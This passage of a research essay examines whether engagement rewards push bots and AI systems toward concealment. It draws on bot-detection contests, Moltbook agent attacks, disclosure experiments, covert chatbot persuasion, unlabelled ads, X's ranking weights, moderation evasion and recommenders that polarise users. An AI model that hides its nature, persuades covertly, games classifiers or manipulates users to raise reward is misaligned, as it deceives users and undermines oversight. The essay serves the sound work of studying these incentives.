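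DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, scored the detectors instead. In its 2015 contest, six teams searched for 39 bots that had posted in favour of vaccination, hidden among 7,038 accounts. A team gained one point for each bot it found and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong guess (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016, *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge*). A team that found them all also gained a point for each day left in the four-week contest. The company Sentimetrix needed 16 days and made one wrong guess, for a score of 39 − 0.25 + 12 = 50.75. The University of Southern California made no wrong guesses and would have won by a quarter of a point without the speed bonus, but it took six days longer, which by the same rule gives 45.

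Ignoring the bonus, a team gained on average by naming any account it thought had more than a one-in-five chance of being a bot. The three leading teams made only eight wrong guesses between them, but they could have made many more and still gained points overall. If a platform removed accounts at that threshold, many of those accounts could belong to innocent users, and penalties do little to favour honesty when honest users receive them too.

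In DARPA's contest, the organisers replayed recorded data from an earlier influence contest, so detection had no consequences for the bots and they could not adapt to it. The teams also knew that bots were present and learned at once whether each guess was right, unlike ordinary users. The contest showed that determined teams could find bots that had been active among real users, but it did not test how bot designers would respond.

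### A contest without a penalty for detection

The University of New South Wales (UNSW) held a much larger contest, Capture the Narrative, from September to October 2025. It took place on a simulated social network in a fictional country about to elect a president. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) reports that 108 teams from 18 Australian universities took part, each working for one of the two candidates. A team could run up to 40 bots built on language models. The bots' audience was 4,000 simulated citizens, also run by language models, who read posts, changed their opinions and then voted. The bots published 7,068,206 posts in four weeks, about 60 per cent of everything on the platform.

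Each team had two scores. The main one, the story score, rose when a citizen changed their opinion on a tracked issue or their choice of candidate. Credit went to every team whose posts the citizen had read since the last update, and changes close to election day counted more. Teams also earned story points when their candidate led a weekly poll or when the simulated journalists quoted their posts. The engagement score counted likes and reposts, with extra weight for posts that reached the platform's front page.

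Bots seem to have lost no points for being detected. Vassar and colleagues describe no such deduction, and the simulated citizens saw the bots as ordinary users. UNSW's *Groundbreaking competition shines spotlight on social media manipulation*, which announced the contest, likewise mentions only points for engagement and for amplifying or suppressing target messages. In the suspicion formula, L was zero, and the chance that a citizen would think an account was a bot was presumably close to zero, however crudely the bot behaved.

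The teams adapted by posting more. Of the 44 participants who described their strategy afterwards, seven said they had switched to spamming, giving up plans for "cohesive and subtle influence" once they saw that the platform rewarded volume. Efforts to appear credible may have declined too. Before the contest, 9 of 42 descriptions involved building a credible persona, and afterwards only 4 of 44 involved personas or fake narratives. The categories and respondents differed between the surveys, so this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if looking genuine took effort and earned no points.

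Plausible content may still have had an advantage. In *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* (Mackey-Laws, 2025), Pearce, one of the organisers, says the posts that spread had "a veneer of respectability" and were not obviously fake or hateful. Mackey-Laws also reports that criticism of a candidate drew more engagement than praise, and that some teams did well through volume alone. The organisers have not published figures that would separate these effects.

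The left-leaning candidate, Victor Hawthorne, won the election with 51.28 per cent of the vote. When Pearce reran the election without the teams' bots, the other candidate won with 50.5 per cent, according to UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* (2025). Hawthorne's share was therefore 1.78 percentage points higher with the bots, or about 71 votes if all 4,000 citizens voted. The organisers conclude in Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative* (2026) that the bots changed the result, but they report only one run of each kind, so some of the difference may be chance. The difference is also a net effect, since about the same number of teams worked for each candidate.

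The points determined which four teams reached the final, but judges chose the winner. They gave first prize to the fourth-placed team, from Queensland University of Technology, which had concentrated on undecided voters and told the judges that scepticism towards the candidate Hawthorne fell sharply in the last week. That is different from suspicion that an account was a bot, but the judges still rewarded something that the three higher-scoring teams had done less of, or less convincingly.

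Vassar and colleagues plan to reward teams in later editions of the competition for identifying and neutralising rivals' bots, and may make each additional post worth less. Teams would then be worse off when rivals noticed their bots. If they worked harder to make the bots difficult to spot, that would be better evidence of an incentive to conceal than the first edition provided, although it would be hard to tell which change was responsible if both rules changed.

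### Moltbook, an unplanned contest

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, meaning programs built on language models that can read, post and vote by themselves. Its posts competed for votes and comments, though nobody designed it as a contest. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of activity, covering 27,269 agents and 137,485 posts. It used pattern matching to flag attacks, such as hidden instructions to other agents or appeals to break free of safety guidelines. Flagged posts averaged a score of 309.3 and 8.0 comments, against 51.3 and 3.8 for other posts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks got six times the engagement.

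Four posts produced much of that difference. They were the highest-scoring posts on the site and together received about 2.77 million points. Zhang and colleagues class all four as social engineering. The detector flagged 15,915 attacks in posts and comments combined, so an average of 309.3 points per attack post implies at most 4.9 million points for all attack posts. The four posts therefore received more than half of the points given to attack posts.

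It is also unclear who cast those votes. The top post scored 730,718, nearly 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers traced the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have to roughly 17,000 human accounts. One post that Zhang and colleagues flagged described a flaw in the voting system and included working code to exploit it. Comment counts are not much more reliable, since Li found that four accounts had written 32 per cent of all comments.

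People probably wrote, or at least prompted, many of the most popular posts. Li sorted 9,838 agents by how regular their posting times were, on the theory that an agent posts on a schedule unless a human operator intervenes. Of these, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous and 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, such as the agents' supposed religion, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Posting times are indirect evidence, and other signs of human involvement in Li's data did not match them. But people could also post directly under an agent's name, and *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some of the content may come from humans imitating agents.

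If so, the sixfold difference is not evidence that AI agents learned to post attacks because attacks earned votes. It could still be evidence of what voters rewarded, since a post earns the same score whoever wrote it, but only if the votes came from many independent readers. The voting figures make that doubtful.

Even if the votes were reliable, the comparison would provide little evidence about concealment, because pattern matching finds attacks with recognisable wording and better-hidden ones would be counted as normal posts. Some of the extra comments also came from agents that had noticed the attack. Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5 per cent of the responses to attack posts as warnings or reports. Each warning posted as a comment raised the comment count, just as the questions prompted by @botcops had raised James's score.

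The people who posted as agents on Moltbook were themselves concealing that they were human. The site attracted attention because machines were supposedly talking to each other, and a manifesto against humanity would presumably have interested fewer readers if they had known a person wrote it. Nobody has measured how much engagement depended on readers believing that a machine had written the posts.

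### From programmers to training

The 2011 contest's scoring rule would reward a training algorithm and a student equally for the same outcome. If a developer trained a model on mentions and follows with the same point values, and removal was as rare as in the contest, the model would gain from provoking accusations, provided it did not lose too many followers. The teams' choices are a less reliable guide than the scoring rule to what training would produce.

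Programmers respond to penalties they expect. Sarah Balham's team designed its whole strategy around spam reports, which turned out to be rare. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns only from the rewards it receives, so a penalty that never occurred during training could not have made the model more cautious. Contests between human programmers may therefore exaggerate how readily the threat of removal leads to concealment.

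People can also decline to use tactics that would score well. Sarah's team tried to respect Twitter's terms of service. Before Capture the Narrative, students tended to agree that they would feel guilty about deliberately spreading misinformation, though those who answered again afterwards agreed less. A reward based on engagement alone does not directly penalize breaking a platform's rules or spreading misinformation, so any restraint in the trained model would have to come from elsewhere, such as its earlier training.

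Contests also apply little optimisation pressure. The 2011 teams could revise their bots once, and the organisers then ranked the three bots. Training a model on millions of reactions can reinforce an advantage far too small for programmers to notice. If concealment raised the score by 1 per cent, comparing three bots with different personalities and posting rates would not reveal the effect, but a long training run might still amplify it.

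Capture the Narrative came somewhat closer to training. Teams could follow their scores on a public leaderboard for four weeks, and some reported testing versions of their posts against each other, which is selection by engagement on a small scale. But students made most of the decisions about what to change, and they could change everything at once. Isolating the effect of suspicion would require keeping the bot the same and varying only what its audience knew, as experiments on disclosure do.

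## Do people respond less when they are told what they are dealing with?

In a disclosure experiment, researchers give two groups of people the same thing and tell only one group what it is. The disclosure penalty is the fall in engagement, trust or purchases when people learn they are dealing with a machine, an advertisement or an attempt to persuade. This penalty is the closest we have to a measurement of E − e, the engagement an output loses when someone becomes suspicious.

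The measured fall probably understates that loss, because some people who aren't told guess the truth and some who are told overlook the notice. If a share s of the untold group and a share t of the told group know what they are dealing with, and the notice has no other effect, the measured difference is (t − s)(E − e), where E − e is the full loss. If a notice raises awareness from 20 to 60 per cent, the measured difference is only 40 per cent of the full loss.

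### Being told that it is a machine

The largest drop in response was in telephone sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) used data from a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by about 80 per cent, which would make it roughly equal to an inexperienced worker's.

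Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its competence had not changed. The negative effect of disclosure was smaller among customers with experience of AI. It was also smaller when the chatbot identified itself later, presumably because the customer had by then heard more of the pitch.

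With other voice chatbots, the fall can be much smaller than 80 per cent. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports another field experiment, in which disclosure at the start of the conversation reduced the probability of a response by about 11 per cent. Responding is a much smaller commitment than buying, so the two results may not conflict.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that separated what people believed about a partner from how the partner behaved. The 698 participants, recruited online, were asked to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by betraying the other. Half played with a bot and half with another person. About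 half of each group were told correctly whether their partner was a bot or a person, and the rest were told the opposite.

Participants cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner they believed to be a bot. This belief made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far. Bots that passed as human drew more cooperation than real humans did, but lost that advantage when participants knew they were bots. Fifty rounds of experience did not close the gap, nor did telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human.

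In the sales calls and the prisoner's dilemma, people who weren't told otherwise would have believed, or at least assumed, that they were dealing with a person. Someone who opens a chatbot app usually knows that it is a machine. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One group saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on their trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity or their intention to use it again. Most participants had probably assumed that they were talking to an AI, so t − s was close to zero. When users already know that a chatbot is a machine, there is little to gain from hiding it.

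### Being told that somebody used AI

People can also lose others' trust by admitting that AI did some of their work. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives some results from a 2025 study by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. The effect persisted among people who knew AI well and used it often.

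The two researchers summarized 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people for the University of Arizona. They report that people lose even more trust when someone else exposes their use of AI than when they admit it themselves.

In a follow-up reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate. When asked to elaborate, they described her conduct as unusual, insincere and "taking the easy route". These are complaints about a person's effort and character, so the trust figures may not apply to a chatbot, because people don't expect a chatbot to make an effort.

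Readers penalize the work itself too, though less heavily. *The authenticity penalty*, an article about research at Wharton, the University of Michigan and NYU Stern, describes 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Ratings were 6.2 per cent lower on average when participants were told that AI was involved, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. In news writing, the effect seems to depend on how the disclosure is worded. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied how much detail readers received about the use of AI, and found that some disclosures did not reduce trust.

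The most relevant evidence for a platform that ranks posts by engagement concerns labels on TikTok posts. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) analysed engagement after TikTok introduced disclosures for AI-generated content, and also ran six preregistered experiments. According to a summary in a research index kept by Prolific, which recruits study participants, the labels reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less connected to the creator and thought the creator had made less effort. Signs of greater effort weakened the effect. Labelled posts on TikTok may differ from unlabelled ones in other ways, so the experiments are important for showing that the label caused the fall.

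### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

People may know that they are talking to a chatbot without knowing that someone has paid for it to mention a product. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalized product promotions into its answers. They divided 179 participants among six versions, which combined one of two models (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o) with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements.

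Between 67 and 88 per cent of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many did not recognise them as advertising. Some mistook the links for references. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" label said they had not noticed it, and only four people clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot to stop the advertisements.

Participants rated the GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one with no advertisements. Labelling the advertisements lowered ratings on every scale, although credibility and helpfulness were still rated higher than in the version without advertisements. An operator choosing by these ratings would pick the version with unlabelled advertisements. However, each group had only about 30 people, so two averages would have to differ by about half a standard deviation before chance became an unlikely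 explanation.

Participants mostly turned against the advertisements only after the survey asked about products in the answers. A rating collected at the end of an ordinary chat would miss this reaction.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether labels change what people choose. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book to receive after the study, using either a search page or a chatbot. One book in five, chosen at random, was secretly "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and reconsider after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

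| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

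The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and an advance warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Detection accuracy was low even with labels, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that some participants saw the labels but didn't connect them to bias in the chatbot.

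Hiding the intent to persuade lowered the share by 20.5 points, far more than labelling did. If the operator's metric were the number of sponsored books chosen, open persuasion would score higher than hidden persuasion, with or without a label.

A penalty for being noticed could reverse that order. Without a label, 22.3 per cent of participants reported bias when the chatbot persuaded freely, against 14.6 per cent when it hid its intent. Per hundred customers, hiding therefore meant 7.7 fewer suspicious customers but also 20.5 fewer sponsored choices. The operator would benefit from hiding only if each suspicious customer led to the loss of more than about 2.7 sponsored choices, which could happen if customers who notice bias stop using the shop. These figures apply to models that were following a written instruction to be subtle, and a model trained on sales might lose fewer sponsored choices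 by hiding.

When customers learned about the sponsorship afterwards, the share who kept their book over the dollar also fell, by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups. A metric recorded when the customer picks the book would miss that change of mind.

### Covert and open persuasion

In a recent field experiment, an open attempt to change people's minds worked better than a hidden one, contrary to what we would expect if people resist whatever they recognise as persuasion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income (a regular unconditional payment to everyone), briefly and only when a conversation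 gave it a natural opening. Another 632 participants used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their position. The rest were a control group.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Many participants changed their minds even though they could tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated a chat on a neutral topic.

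The experiment did not isolate the effect of openness, though, because the open conversation contained much more persuasion. Four in ten participants in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When it did come up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Adjusting for the people who never received the covert argument raises its estimated effect only to 0.068 standard deviations, but that still compares a brief mention with a sustained argument. A direct test would give people the same arguments with and without a notice.

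Willingness to keep using the chatbot is closer to engagement than opinion change is, and it was 0.113 standard deviations lower in the covert group than in the control group. Willingness to recommend the chatbot was lower by the same amount. The covert group was also slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The group's use did not detectably fall, but the researchers paid everyone for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. No group used an openly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks, so we don't know how many users one would have lost.

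Velez and colleagues also compared covert and open replies to the same messages. They took 437 conversations in which the covert chatbot had raised basic income in its first reply, generated a reply under the open instruction, and scored both with a reward model. The covert reply scored higher in 67 per cent of pairs, by 0.41 standard deviations on average. It scored higher in 80 per cent of the pairs where the open reply also raised basic income, but the scores were about the same where the open reply did not.

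Rewarding changes of opinion would therefore favour the open conversation, provided users agreed to have it, while training on this reward model would favour the covert replies. The covert replies may score higher for reasons other than concealment, since someone who asks for help with a budget may dislike a long argument about government policy whether or not it arouses suspicion.

Telling people they are talking to a machine can even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's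 mind. The effect may differ for political views, which people may defend harder.

Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a similar effect on political topics. People were more open to the opposing side when they thought a message came from AI, and more willing to share its arguments. Shares are an engagement metric, so disclosure could raise engagement here, as accusations raised the score of the bot James in the 2011 contest.

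A warning can also reduce engagement without reducing the chatbot's influence. The chatbot in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues always took the user's side. Two of the banners warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The warnings lowered participants' stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, and lowered their trust by similar amounts. But they barely changed how convinced participants were that they were in the right, and didn't make them more willing to repair the conflict. Such a warning would slightly reduce the reward of a chatbot trained on return visits, but would give users almost no protection.

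### Why there is no single penalty

Averaging these results into one figure for E − e would have no clear meaning, because they are reported in different units. Luo and colleagues report a relative fall in purchases, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues a difference in percentage points, and Ibrahim and colleagues a difference in standard deviations. An 80 per cent fall is 8 percentage points if one customer in ten would otherwise have bought, and 40 if half would have. Even if all the results were converted to standard deviations, a given change in trust would not correspond to a fixed number of purchases or clicks.

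Disclosure can also move outcomes in opposite directions. If it makes people trust a chatbot less but also argue with it less, the average effect might be zero, even though an operator that rewards trust and one that rewards persuasion would face opposite incentives. The relevant penalty is the one for the outcome the operator measures, among the people who use its system.

The evidence that disclosing AI makes people respond less favorably is strongest for trust in people who admit using it and for ratings of creative writing, because many experiments have found the same effect. The evidence on purchases comes from one large field experiment on sales calls, and its result should apply best to people who would otherwise assume the caller was human. The fall in cooperation is also well measured, but in an online game between strangers. Among people who already knew they were using a chatbot,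 telling them it was a machine had no detectable effect, but warning them about a specific fault made them slightly less likely to say they would return.

In advertising, labels lowered ratings in a small experiment but did not significantly change choices in a much larger one. Disclosure does not generally make attempts to change opinions less effective, and disclosing that the persuader is a machine may help it persuade. Labels probably reduce clicks and likes on posts, at least on TikTok, but that finding needs to be repeated on other platforms before it can be generalised.

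### From a penalty to an incentive

A system that says nothing may still be found out, and exposure may cost more than an admission would have, as it did for the people in Schilke and Reimann's 2025 research. Suppose that an undisclosed output earns E, a disclosed one earns e<sub>d</sub>, and one that somebody else exposes earns e<sub>x</sub>. Staying silent pays as long as the chance of exposure is below

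(E − e<sub>d</sub>) / (E − e<sub>x</sub>).

If trust is 100 without disclosure, 82 after an admission and 70 after exposure, silence preserves more trust on average until the chance of exposure reaches 60 per cent. In the sales calls, disclosure already lost about 80 per cent of purchases, and exposure can at most lose all of them. On lost purchases alone, silence would be more profitable until the chance of exposure reached about 80 per cent. Complaints, cancellations or, where the law requires disclosure, fines would lower that threshold.

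These thresholds describe what a reward would favour. In the experiments, researchers decided what people were told, and no system trained on the results of choosing between disclosure and silence. The bot in the prisoner's dilemma came closest, because its reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted to its payoffs during the game. The algorithm's estimate of its expected payoff fell further when human partners knew they were playing with a bot. The bot learned to expect less cooperation, which made it less likely to attempt a cooperative solution, but it had no action that could change what its partners had been told.

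## What do recommender systems reward near the limits of what is allowed?

In the disclosure experiments, researchers controlled what people knew, but on social media the writer of a post controls much of that, and the platform's ranking determines how many people the post reaches. X is the easiest platform to examine because it has published the weights in its ranking formula twice, in 2023 (as Twitter) and in 2026.

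### How a ranking score counts reports

Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter's 2023 formula multiplied the predicted probability of each reaction, such as a like, a reply or a report, by a fixed weight and added up the results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", and −369 for a report. Some early accounts give other figures. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) gave a reply the weight of 27 retweets, perhaps because Twitter changed the published file soon after releasing it.

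JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will do something, such as reply to a post or report it. The formula never counts the reports a post has already received, so one report does not cancel 27 replies, even though the weight on a report (−369) is about 27 times the size of the weight on a reply (13.5). A rise of one percentage point in the predicted chance of a report does cancel a rise of about 27 points in the predicted chance of a reply, but reports are so rare that real differences are much smaller. A 0.1 per cent chance of a report takes 0.369 off the score, about what a 2.7 per cent chance of a reply adds.

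X published the code of a new system in January 2026 but left out the weights, and researchers told Engadget that this was no win for transparency (2026). It added the weights in August, along with details of its filters, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The new system predicts about sixty reactions and still adds them up. A like kept its weight of 0.5, while a reply fell to 5 and a report changed to −234. A report now weighs 47 times as much as a reply, up from 27. If the viewer and the poster follow each other, however, a predicted reply to an original post has a weight of 20, so a report weighs only about 12 times as much.

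Here are three invented posts by strangers, scored on likes, replies and reports alone.

| Post | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of report | Score, 2023 | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.148 | 0.077 |
| Provocative | 6% | 4% | 0.10% | 0.201 | −0.004 |
| Provocative, fewer reports | 6% | 4% | 0.03% | 0.459 | 0.160 |

The 2023 weights rank the provocative post above the calm one, and the 2026 weights reverse that order. But a version that provokes just as many replies with fewer reports ranks higher under both. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* advises businesses to post content that "excites users enough to reply, but never enough to report".

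The third post may have fewer reports because its author removed an insult or because the author made it harder to recognise, and the post gets the same score in both cases. If earlier viewers didn't notice what was wrong with similar posts, the model will predict few reports for this one too, as with the reward model trained on booking ratings.

JOPR also describes a limit on the penalty. When a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below the score of every post with a positive total. Once a post is in that band, a higher risk of reports can only lower its rank among other posts that few people will see.

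### Posts close to the line

Platforms also remove posts that break their rules, which creates an incentive to make posts that nearly do. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), wrote that, according to the company's research, people engaged more with a post, on average, the closer it came to breaking the rules, even when they said afterwards that they disliked it. This held for almost every category of content, including revealing photographs and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech. It also seemed to hold wherever the company drew the line, so a stricter rule would only shift the incentive to posts that nearly broke the new rule.

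Facebook's remedy was to show such "borderline" posts to fewer people the closer they came to the line. Packt Hub reported at the time that the company hoped to curb misinformation, hate speech and bullying. The evidence came from the company itself, in an essay. AlgorithmWatch's *Why Zuckerberg's "Independent Governance and Oversight" board is not gonna fly* assumed that about two dozen policy staff and lawyers had helped write it. The essay's engagement curve has no scale, so outsiders can't tell how much engagement a post gained by approaching the line.

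A small model shows what a creator would do. Let x be how close a post comes to the line, from 0 for a harmless post to 1 for one that reaches it. The post draws engagement g(x) if it stays up, and the platform removes it with probability r(x) before anyone engages with it. The creator therefore maximises

g(x)(1 − r(x)).

Suppose g(x) = 1 + x, so that a post at the line would draw twice the engagement of a harmless one. Suppose also that r(x) = x<sup>4</sup>, so that the platform removes few posts far from the line and every post at it. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 4x<sup>3</sup> − 5x<sup>4</sup> = 0, and the creator does best at x ≈ 0.53. With weaker enforcement, r(x) = x<sup>8</sup>, the equation becomes 1 − 8x<sup>7</sup> − 9x<sup>8</sup> = 0 and the best x rises to about 0.68.

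We can model Facebook's remedy by multiplying the engagement by 1 − cx, where c is the share of its reach that a post at the limit of what is allowed would lose.

| Enforcement | Best x | Chance of removal | Expected engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = x<sup>4</sup> | 0.53 | 8.0% | 1.41 |
| r = x<sup>8</sup> | 0.68 | 4.8% | 1.60 |
| r = x<sup>8</sup>, c = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.2% | 1.12 |
| r = x<sup>8</sup>, c = 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

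Under the weaker enforcement, the creator posts more extreme material, but 4.8 per cent of the posts are removed instead of 8 per cent. A company that judged its platform by the removal rate would think the platform had improved.

Demotion works better than removal in this model because it reduces the gain from every step toward the line, whereas the risk of removal is tiny until a post gets close. But with these numbers, creators still have some reason to move toward the line unless posts there lose all their reach.

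So far the creator can only choose x, and has nothing to hide. But the platform acts on what its classifiers and moderators notice, and they may notice less than the audience does. The change from x<sup>4</sup> to x<sup>8</sup> could also describe a creator who has found wording that the platform's checks often miss. Expected engagement rises from 1.41 to 1.60, so the creator gains from the new wording unless it puts off more than about 12 per cent of the audience.

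Demotion has the same weakness. Suppose a disguise makes a post look only half as close to the line as it is. A creator facing the full cut in reach (c = 1) then in effect faces the half cut, and the best x goes from 0 back up to 0.46. The disguise benefits the creator if it loses less than about 11 per cent of the audience.

### How people adapt to moderation

People change their wording in response to enforcement. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted eating disorders, in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*. After Instagram restricted searches for several of their tags, members adopted altered spellings, which became more elaborate over time. A decline in the original tags would therefore be a poor measure of whether people had stopped discussing the subject. Participation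 and support for the disorders were 15 to 30 per cent higher in the communities that used the altered spellings, and their posts contained more about self-harm. The most committed members may have been the most willing to switch, so the comparison doesn't prove that the restrictions made anyone worse.

Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* and found similar habits. The creators tried to anticipate how TikTok's software would read a video, then chose coded words that it would miss but their intended viewers would understand. In the suspicion formula, coded words lower the chance that the platform checks a video while engagement stays about the same.

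But many of these creators used coded words to protect videos they thought the rules allowed. They described moderation as random, inaccurate and biased against marginalised groups. Hiding an acceptable video from a faulty classifier doesn't conceal anything objectionable, yet a count of coded words would lump these creators together with people who promote eating disorders. Frequent errors by moderators also give honest people a reason to use coded words, and the more of them do so, the less a coded word reveals about the person using it.

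Creators have to find out what a platform detects before they can adapt to it. In 2023, Twitter withheld most of the code for training its safety classifiers, for fear that people would use it to game the system. Narayanan thought this a significant omission, since platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone. X now lets people who post regularly download a record of the labels it has applied to their posts and accounts. They can use the record to complain about mistaken labels, but people whom X has labelled correctly can also use it to see which of their posts X did not label.

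X has also begun to label posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's commentary on the code X released in December 2026. X says that when it ranks a post with the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted". Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. If it is, creators who used to beg for replies can either stop or make their requests harder to recognise, and nobody has yet published data on which they choose.

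### Ranking systems that change their users

In all of these cases, people adapted to a ranking system that rewarded some posts over others. A system that learns from engagement might also learn to change its audience, and Everitt and colleagues showed that it can have an incentive to do so. A user with strong, narrow interests is easier to please than one with varied interests, so a system that made users more predictable would get more clicks later.

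Whether a system learns to do this depends partly on how far into the future its training counts rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, whose title refers to a system changing the data it will later receive. They built a simple game in which one action lowers the reward now and raises it at the next step. They rewarded the learner only for the present step, so it had no reason to take that action.

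They then added an outer loop that trained several copies of the learner in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with altered copies of the best. Copies that happened to take the action with the lower immediate reward did better over the whole period, because their earlier choices raised their later rewards. The outer loop selected these copies, and some learners came to favor future reward over immediate reward. In a simulated recommender, strong outer-loop training likewise improved performance through content that changed users' interests and whether they returned.

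Week-long A/B tests are also an outer loop, so they could select a model for effects that take days to appear, even if the model only predicts reactions to single posts. Krueger and colleagues removed the behaviour in their tests by rotating the learners among environments, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to recommend political content to simulated users, rewarding it for engagement over time. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then serve them content that suited their new views, although nobody had told it to polarise anyone. The researchers had designed the simulated users to be polarised by such content, so the result shows what an algorithm will do when users are susceptible,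 but leaves open whether real users are.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to look for such effects before a system is deployed. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how an undeployed recommender would change users' preferences. They compared the predicted change with a baseline regarded as safe, such as how preferences would have developed without the system's influence, and penalized the recommender for departing from it. In simulation, the penalized recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still drew engagement. However, somebody has to choose the baseline, and no real user's preferences develop without outside influence.

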